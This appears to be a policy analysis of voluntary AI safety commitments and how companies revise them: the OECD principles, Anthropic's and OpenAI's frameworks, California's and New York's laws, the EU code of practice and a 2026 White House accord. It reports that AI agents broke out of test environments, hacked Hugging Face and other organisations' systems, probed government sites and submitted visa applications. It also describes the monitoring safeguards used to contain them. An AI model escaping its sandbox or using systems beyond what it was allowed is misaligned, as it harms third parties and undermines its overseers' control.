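The OECD's principles require little of anyone. All but the first contain qualifications such as "as appropriate", "where feasible and useful" or "consistent with the state of the art", and the first is an aspiration about people and the planet. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken them. This probably helped 42 governments agree on them, but it cannot explain why legislators preferred them to competing codes, most of which were just as mild.

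Government membership explains more, because the countries that adopted the principles also write laws, and their officials sit on the working party that maintains the text. This connection can matter even without a lasting steward. The Commission's expert group stopped work in 2020, but its principles reached the AI Act because the Commission, which had appointed the group, also drafted the law.

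IEEE, the engineering society, has hundreds of thousands of members and long experience of maintaining standards. It spent almost three years on *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 300-page work on the ethics of automated systems. Kayser-Bril, in *Ethical guidelines issued by engineers' organization fail to gain traction*, judged it a disappointment soon after it appeared in 2019. That judgment came early, and IEEE has since developed technical standards from the project. But its members are individual engineers, who cannot commit their employers or governments.

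The OECD's work as a steward mattered most in 2023, when it updated its definition of AI. Without the new definition, European negotiators would have had to choose between a text that predated ChatGPT and one of their own. UNESCO also has a permanent staff, and 193 member states adopted its recommendation, which is more demanding than the OECD's and rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. But UNESCO deliberately offered no single definition of AI because it expected that any definition would need to change over time, whereas the OECD already had one and was willing to change it.

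A shared definition is also easy for companies to accept, because it settles which systems a law covers and leaves the duties to the legislature. Its spread is good evidence of the OECD's influence but little evidence of whether companies follow the five principles. The principles may yet have more effect on the law, since the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines took fifteen years to reach a binding European directive.

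## Who may rewrite the safety frameworks of AI companies

Google could delete its ban on weapons work in 2025 because nobody outside the company had a say in the text. Outsiders also have little say in the safety frameworks that AI companies have published since 2023. Each company chooses which dangers to test for, judges the results itself, and can change the rules afterwards.

If a company can change a promise on its own, the promise constrains it only as far as changing it would hurt the company. Suppose keeping the promise would cost $60 million in delayed sales. Breaking it openly would cost $80 million, because customers and regulators would lose trust, but publishing a weaker version first would cost only $30 million. The company will publish the weaker version and then do what the old one forbade. Raising the cost of an open breach to $200 million would make no difference, because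 the company would still revise the promise first.

When a company revises its safety framework, the harm to the company comes mostly from other people's reactions. Employees may resign, journalists may report the change, and legislators may decide that voluntary promises are not enough. A company can also make revision harder, for example by requiring an outside body to approve changes. Some revision is desirable, as it was for NIH's recombinant DNA rules, but the laboratories bound by those rules could not rewrite them.

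### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to search their models for dangers with the help of outside testers, share information about risks, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

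The promises were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect, and nobody had the job of checking what the companies did. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best, presumably because few of them worked at the frontier.

Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company would set its own thresholds for when a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain what it would do on reaching them. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

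By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Publishing a framework was the simplest part of the promise, but some signatories still had not done it a year after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed under its old name, Zhipu. It also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

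### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

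The 16 companies averaged 52 percent in the published version of the study by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, or four indicators, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for securing model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. That category had three indicators, so across the 16 companies the researchers found evidence of about eight security practices out of a possible 48.

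These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise without publicising it scored the same as one that broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A low score is probably most misleading on security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero also build few models of their own and so have few weights to protect. The 17 percent figure therefore shows that outsiders had almost no way of knowing whether companies guarded their weights, not that most companies left them unguarded.

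The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places. This may be because they kept more of their promises or because they employ more people to write about safety. The scores also cannot show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. OpenAI, for example, was already using outside testers before it signed.

### From a test to a consequence

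Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House list. Most consist of if-then rules: if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

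OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks shows how such a rule works in practice, because an unreleased model called Astra reached it in 2026.

1. The framework defines the danger. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.
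2. OpenAI tests the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that internal tests and expert assessments had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out this level.
3. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.
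4. The safeguards take effect. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent.
5. OpenAI makes a final judgement. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards.

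The rule seems to have had some effect on OpenAI. The company acted before it was sure, and it estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the covered models. If a monitor raises a top-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided which safeguards were sufficient. Its advisory group cannot overrule its leaders, and the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to end the leaders' power to override the group.

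### How three companies changed their texts

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable models without them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised what they promise about pausing or competitors.

| Company | Original on pausing | Later version on pausing | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: would "pause the scaling" of its models if its safety procedures fell behind | 2026: no automatic pause | 2023: exception only for an extreme emergency. 2024: might lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without them. 2026: an appendix on competitors |
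| OpenAI | 2023: would develop a model further only if its risk was "high" or below after safeguards | 2025: would halt work on a Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards | 2023: no clause. 2025: "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: would "put on hold" deployment or development if safeguards were not ready, or take other precautions | 2025: a response plan and a review before release | 2024: no clause. 2025: its own adoption of the measures may depend on whether others "adopt similar protocols" |

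Anthropic made the largest change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy used to require a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous ability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the February 2026 revision the most significant yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls the old rule a "binary trigger" and the new responses more flexible. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

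The old promise always had an exception, however. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to threaten a global catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version extended this exception to cases where another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Few people outside the field are likely to have noticed the footnote.

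OpenAI attached conditions to its competitor clause. Before lowering its requirements, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions, especially the public announcement, make the clause harder to use, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them.

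The companies also differ in who may approve a revision. Under Anthropic's 2024 version, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who do not own shares in the company. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to an outside check, though the board does not have to follow the trustees' advice. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

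Anthropic publishes every version of its policy and, for recent versions, a copy with the changes marked. It issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. Some of these changes may well keep the policy in line with new evidence. But few outsiders have time to study a new text every month or so, which makes each change easier for the company to make.

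### What the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Scores ranged from 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 revision of its framework.

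The scores are low partly because the researchers compared AI companies with industries that have managed accidents for decades. They also scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Other AI companies' existing promises are a better comparison. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting commitments that others have already made.

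Several of the gaps make it easier to weaken a framework unnoticed. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Without a defined limit, nobody can show that a revision has raised it. Most frameworks also use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps such as pausing development, so a company can decline to pause without revising anything. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave no role to internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker over time with no clear justification, and that outsiders often could not tell a sensible update from a retreat.

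The Future of Life Institute was harsher in its July 2026 index, reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The reviewers wrote that the retreats from these pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

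Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Less worried reviewers might have given higher grades. The finding about pause pledges depends less on who the reviewers are, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. However, "voided" describes Anthropic's change better than OpenAI's.

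### The argument about pausing alone

Anthropic (2026) presented its new policy as an improvement that kept what had worked and made the company more open about its decisions. It now publishes regular risk reports and a plan for future safety work, and has rules for outside review. It also argues in the policy that a careful company might make the world less safe by pausing alone, because the "developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a statement in which the company also blamed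 a lack of effective regulation.

Competitor clauses rest on a similar argument, that one more dangerous model adds little risk if another is already available. Suppose the first unguarded release of a model that can plan cyberattacks raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 8 percentage points, and each later release by another company adds 1 point. If every company refuses to add more than 2 points, none will release such a model first. But once a less careful rival does, the others can follow. After five more releases the total increase is 13 points, though each of the five stayed within the 2-point limit. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors in this way could let standards fall across the industry.

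Critics mostly object to the broken promise, whatever they think of the new policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls that Anthropic's employees never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, and argues that the policy could have said so if that had been the intention. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether people can trust Anthropic's other commitments after the change. He also reports the defence by Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic but was not there when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments, and prefers ambitious goals that the company does not strictly promise to meet.

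The critics have the better argument about the promise. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and its emergency exception shows that the drafters had considered reckless rivals. A pledge to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one. Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would do more harm than good, and if it believes this, changing its policy openly is more honest than keeping a promise it expects to break. But in that case, the original promise protected outsiders much less than it seemed to.

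By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, according to the Future of Life Institute. Each wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and none offered to stop first.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Acting alone, OpenAI did pause some of its training a few weeks later. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported a pause in "frontier training efforts", while ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported a pause in "some" training. OpenAI's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), supports the more cautious account. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards,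 for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI gave two main reasons. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Astra, which had no part in that attack, then turned out to be possibly Critical. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the Astra slowdown as required by the framework, which fits the rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development. But the two-week pause also covered other models, and OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The framework therefore explains the restrictions on Astra better than the pause, which OpenAI might well have ordered after the Hugging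 Face attack even if it had never published a framework.

Outsiders could not verify the pause. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays readers' complaints that they had to take OpenAI's word for its security improvements. Some suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. No public evidence supports either suspicion, but nothing OpenAI published would rule them out. The article also reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

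The August pause is some evidence against the view that no company can risk stopping while its rivals continue. But it was short, and OpenAI had just had a very public accident, which gave it reasons to stop that a pledge alone would not. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company paused again in September, after its agents behaved unexpectedly towards government websites. Both pauses followed an incident as well as whatever the company's own tests had shown.

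### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company reaches it when AI's contribution to research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The worry is that models could then become dangerous faster than anyone can test them or build safeguards.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based the judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on current models. In an earlier version of the filing, the company had said only that it might soon meet the threshold. On 9 November, in a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though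 it was uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's private data when it reviewed the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had also recently changed that threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the update among the changes to its policy since the previous report, but outsiders who wanted to know whether AI research had passed a danger point had to take the change into account.

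METR's review is nonetheless a stronger check than anything Wang and colleagues could find in public documents, because its evaluators saw internal evidence and published a disagreement with the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers. METR could disclose the removal, but readers still have to trust METR, much as the public has to trust INPO's unpublished ratings of nuclear plants.

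Anthropic's original policy required the company to pause if it reached a threshold without the matching safeguards. Under the 2026 version, reaching the research threshold did not automatically trigger a pause. Yet on 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that presents the company's voluntary actions alongside proposals for legislation.

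Pausing general release does little about the danger that the research threshold describes, because that danger comes from Anthropic's own use of its models in research. The pause could still reduce misuse by the public, and it costs Anthropic sales. The company had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier, so it was doing more than its policy on pausing now required, and it could probably resume releases without breaking or revising that policy. The July version of the policy was still in force in early December.

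## AI promises that become legal duties and the 2026 White House accord

A company that weakens or breaks its own safety framework mostly risks criticism. However, a voluntary promise can gain legal force in at least four ways:

- A statute can require companies to make the promise and keep it.
- A regulator can accept a voluntary code as proof that a company obeys a broader law.
- A contract can include the promise, as NIH's grants included the recombinant DNA rules. A hospital that buys an AI service could require the supplier to follow its published framework. The hospital could then sue over a breach, but people outside the contract usually could not.
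- Consumer-protection and securities law can punish a company that misled customers or investors about what it does.

California and New York now require safety frameworks by law. The European Union accepts adherence to a voluntary code as proof of compliance with its AI Act. All three sets of rules cover only developers of very large models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
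|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
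| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which largely followed their advice. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

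SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, an idea it borrowed from the companies. The framework must cover subjects that most companies already covered, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. But each company still decides where to set its thresholds and which safeguards are good enough.

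Besides the framework, the law requires companies to publish a report before releasing each new frontier model, send risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). Companies must also protect whistleblowers and, as ZwillGen (2025) notes, update their frameworks every year. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how well they follow their own frameworks.

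A company may still weaken its framework. It has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, but the state cannot reject those reasons, and the law then enforces the weaker version. The company in the earlier example would lose $60 million by keeping its promise, $80 million by breaking it openly and $30 million by revising it first. It would still revise under SB 53, which adds up to $1 million per violation to the cost of an open breach but little more than paperwork to the cost of a revision.

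Anthropic dropped its automatic pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It had published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its most demanding promises out of the document the law enforces. SB 53 is more useful against a company that would otherwise publish nothing or quietly ignore what it had published.

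The first public dispute under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Vague wording thus gives a company a defence against accusations of breach. No penalty under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026.

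### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York followed it closely. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. They dropped the ban and cut the top penalty to $3 million.

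New York's final act uses the same parts of company frameworks as SB 53, and a company can weaken its framework in the same way. The act also sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report on them each year. The office can't stop a company from lowering its standards, but its staff will be responsible for reading each new version of the framework. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company can have broken it yet.

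### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are very general, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how a company can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses must still obey the Act, but has to show that it complies in some other way.

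The code borrows the structure of company frameworks, including risk levels, safeguards for each level and a decision before release. It also requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must use independent outside evaluators, with limited exceptions, and give the Commission's AI Office their full frameworks. The public may see less than in California, because companies need only publish a summary, and only where this helps to manage the risks.

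A signatory may revise its framework if it records what it changed and why. But the AI Act requires the company to reduce serious risks regardless of what its framework contains. If the new version is too weak, the Commission can act even if the company follows it fully. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million. Even a 10 percent chance of that fine has an expected cost of €60 million, which could easily exceed the savings from a weaker framework.

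This makes the EU's approach the strongest of the three on paper, but the Commission would have to show that a framework was inadequate, and experts disagree about what adequate means. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026, and no fine appears to have become public since.

### Suing over a broken promise

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used much older laws. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. According to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing,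 but had publicly disclosed only 27.

Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A spokesperson for OpenAI replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. The court has not yet decided the case.

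Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Together they would owe $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson, mostly by counting how often its misleading marketing had reached people. Bonta also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI operates, which could matter more than the money.

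Investors can also sue a company that makes materially false statements when it sells shares, which gives Anthropic a reason to be careful as it prepares to go public. Its prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

This kind of liability may lead companies to promise less. It punishes a company for saying one thing and doing another, so a company can protect itself by announcing a weaker policy and following it. American courts also tend to treat vague assurances as too general to mislead anyone, so a cautious lawyer would prefer that a company promise to "strive for safety" rather than to pause at a named threshold. American websites responded similarly when the FTC began to enforce their privacy policies.

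### A federal review that nobody outside can read

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 the president ordered officials to design a process for reviewing frontier models, and on 4 August several AI companies agreed to the resulting process at the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that a developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national-security risks, but Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones.

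The administration did not plan to publish the arrangement, so outsiders cannot check whether a company follows it or whether officials have since relaxed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to companies does not work. Adam Thierer, who usually defends soft law, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". He presumably doubts that a company can safely refuse a request from a government that buys its products and can investigate it.

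### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The six companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

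1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), and that prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

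The clause on hacking followed a series of accidents. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta had disclosed a similar incident. According to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

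Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated a draft. Meta therefore had a large part in writing rules that would bind it.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text allows that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to.

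A signatory can weaken its safety framework without breaking the accord. The four points require controls that work as intended, but each company decides how strict those controls are. If a company raised the level of risk at which it stops a release, its auditor could still truthfully report that the controls were working.

### The task force and its deadlines

In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It first issued a directive after another accident. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan,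 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The FTC could in principle pursue a signatory for deception if that signatory claimed to follow the accord but did not.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
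|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

These dates make failure easier to see than it was under the White House commitments of 2023, which had no dates. By February, journalists can ask each company to name its auditor. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft" to it.

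The deadlines leave most of the hard questions about auditing open. A company must hire an auditor by 31 December, but the audit itself has no completion date. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the five milestones requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could therefore assess controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells audits of this kind and would profit from stricter standards, but she is right about the gap. A company could meet the deadline by hiring experienced evaluators and giving them months of access to its unreleased models, or by paying a consultancy to check its paperwork for a week.

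### What supporters and critics make of it

Supporters value the accord's flexibility. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that it is in many ways a positive step, though it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including to find new ways to make models safer. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start".

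Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, questions putting so much faith in self-policing, given the hacking incidents and the models' growing abilities. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the risks. He argues that developers make unsafe decisions because other people bear the consequences.

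Pascal's objection is harder to answer. An auditor can tell a board about a danger, but if most of the harm would fall on outsiders, the board may reasonably conclude that shareholders are better off if the company takes the risk. The accord doesn't change that calculation. Narayanan's point about flexibility is a better argument against writing technical details into law than against penalizing a company that ignores its auditor.

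### Bills in Congress

Congress has not turned any of this into law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft called the Great American AI Act (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The same month, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counted companies' voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks for a federal system. By September the two parties were at an impasse. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had overtaken the principles in an earlier House report and that consensus was "elusive". Trump still opposed legislation.

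Trahan also co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, as Nolan reported in August. She argued that a civilian agency should do this work, not the national-security services, so that people can see and question it. Such an agency could address the complaint that outsiders cannot read the August arrangement, but companies could still weaken their frameworks unless the agency could reject new versions. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

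## Which features went with staying power across the cases

The AI laws and the 2026 accord are too new to show what makes a voluntary rule last, so the evidence has to come from older cases. The table compares these cases with the eight proposed explanations. Y means yes or mostly, P means partly or only for some of the period, N means no, and a question mark means the evidence is inconclusive. "Threat" means the threat of legislation when the rule began.

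| Case | General wording | Leverage | Open revision | Self-enforcing | Threat | Inspection with penalties | Steward | Absorbed into law | Survival | Influence | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy principles of 1973 | Y | P | N | N | N | P | P | Y | Y | Y | ? |
| Five US privacy programmes, 1997–2007 | Y | N | N | N | Y | P | P | N | N | N | ? |
| NIH guidelines | N | Y | Y | N | P | P | Y | P | Y | Y | Y |
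| Genome-editing statement of 2015 | Y | N | N | N | N | N | N | ? | P | ? | P |
| Core internet protocols | N | P | Y | Y | N | N | Y | N | Y | Y | Y |
| Robots.txt | N | P | P | P | N | N | P | P | Y | Y | P |
| Do Not Track | Y | N | P | N | P | N | P | N | N | P | N |
| Video game ratings | P | Y | N | N | Y | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | Y |
| INPO (nuclear power) | ? | Y | N | P | P | Y | Y | N | Y | P | Y |
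| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Y | N | N | N | P | P | Y | N | Y | ? | P |
| Nanomaterial reporting schemes | ? | N | N | N | P | N | P | P | N | P | N |
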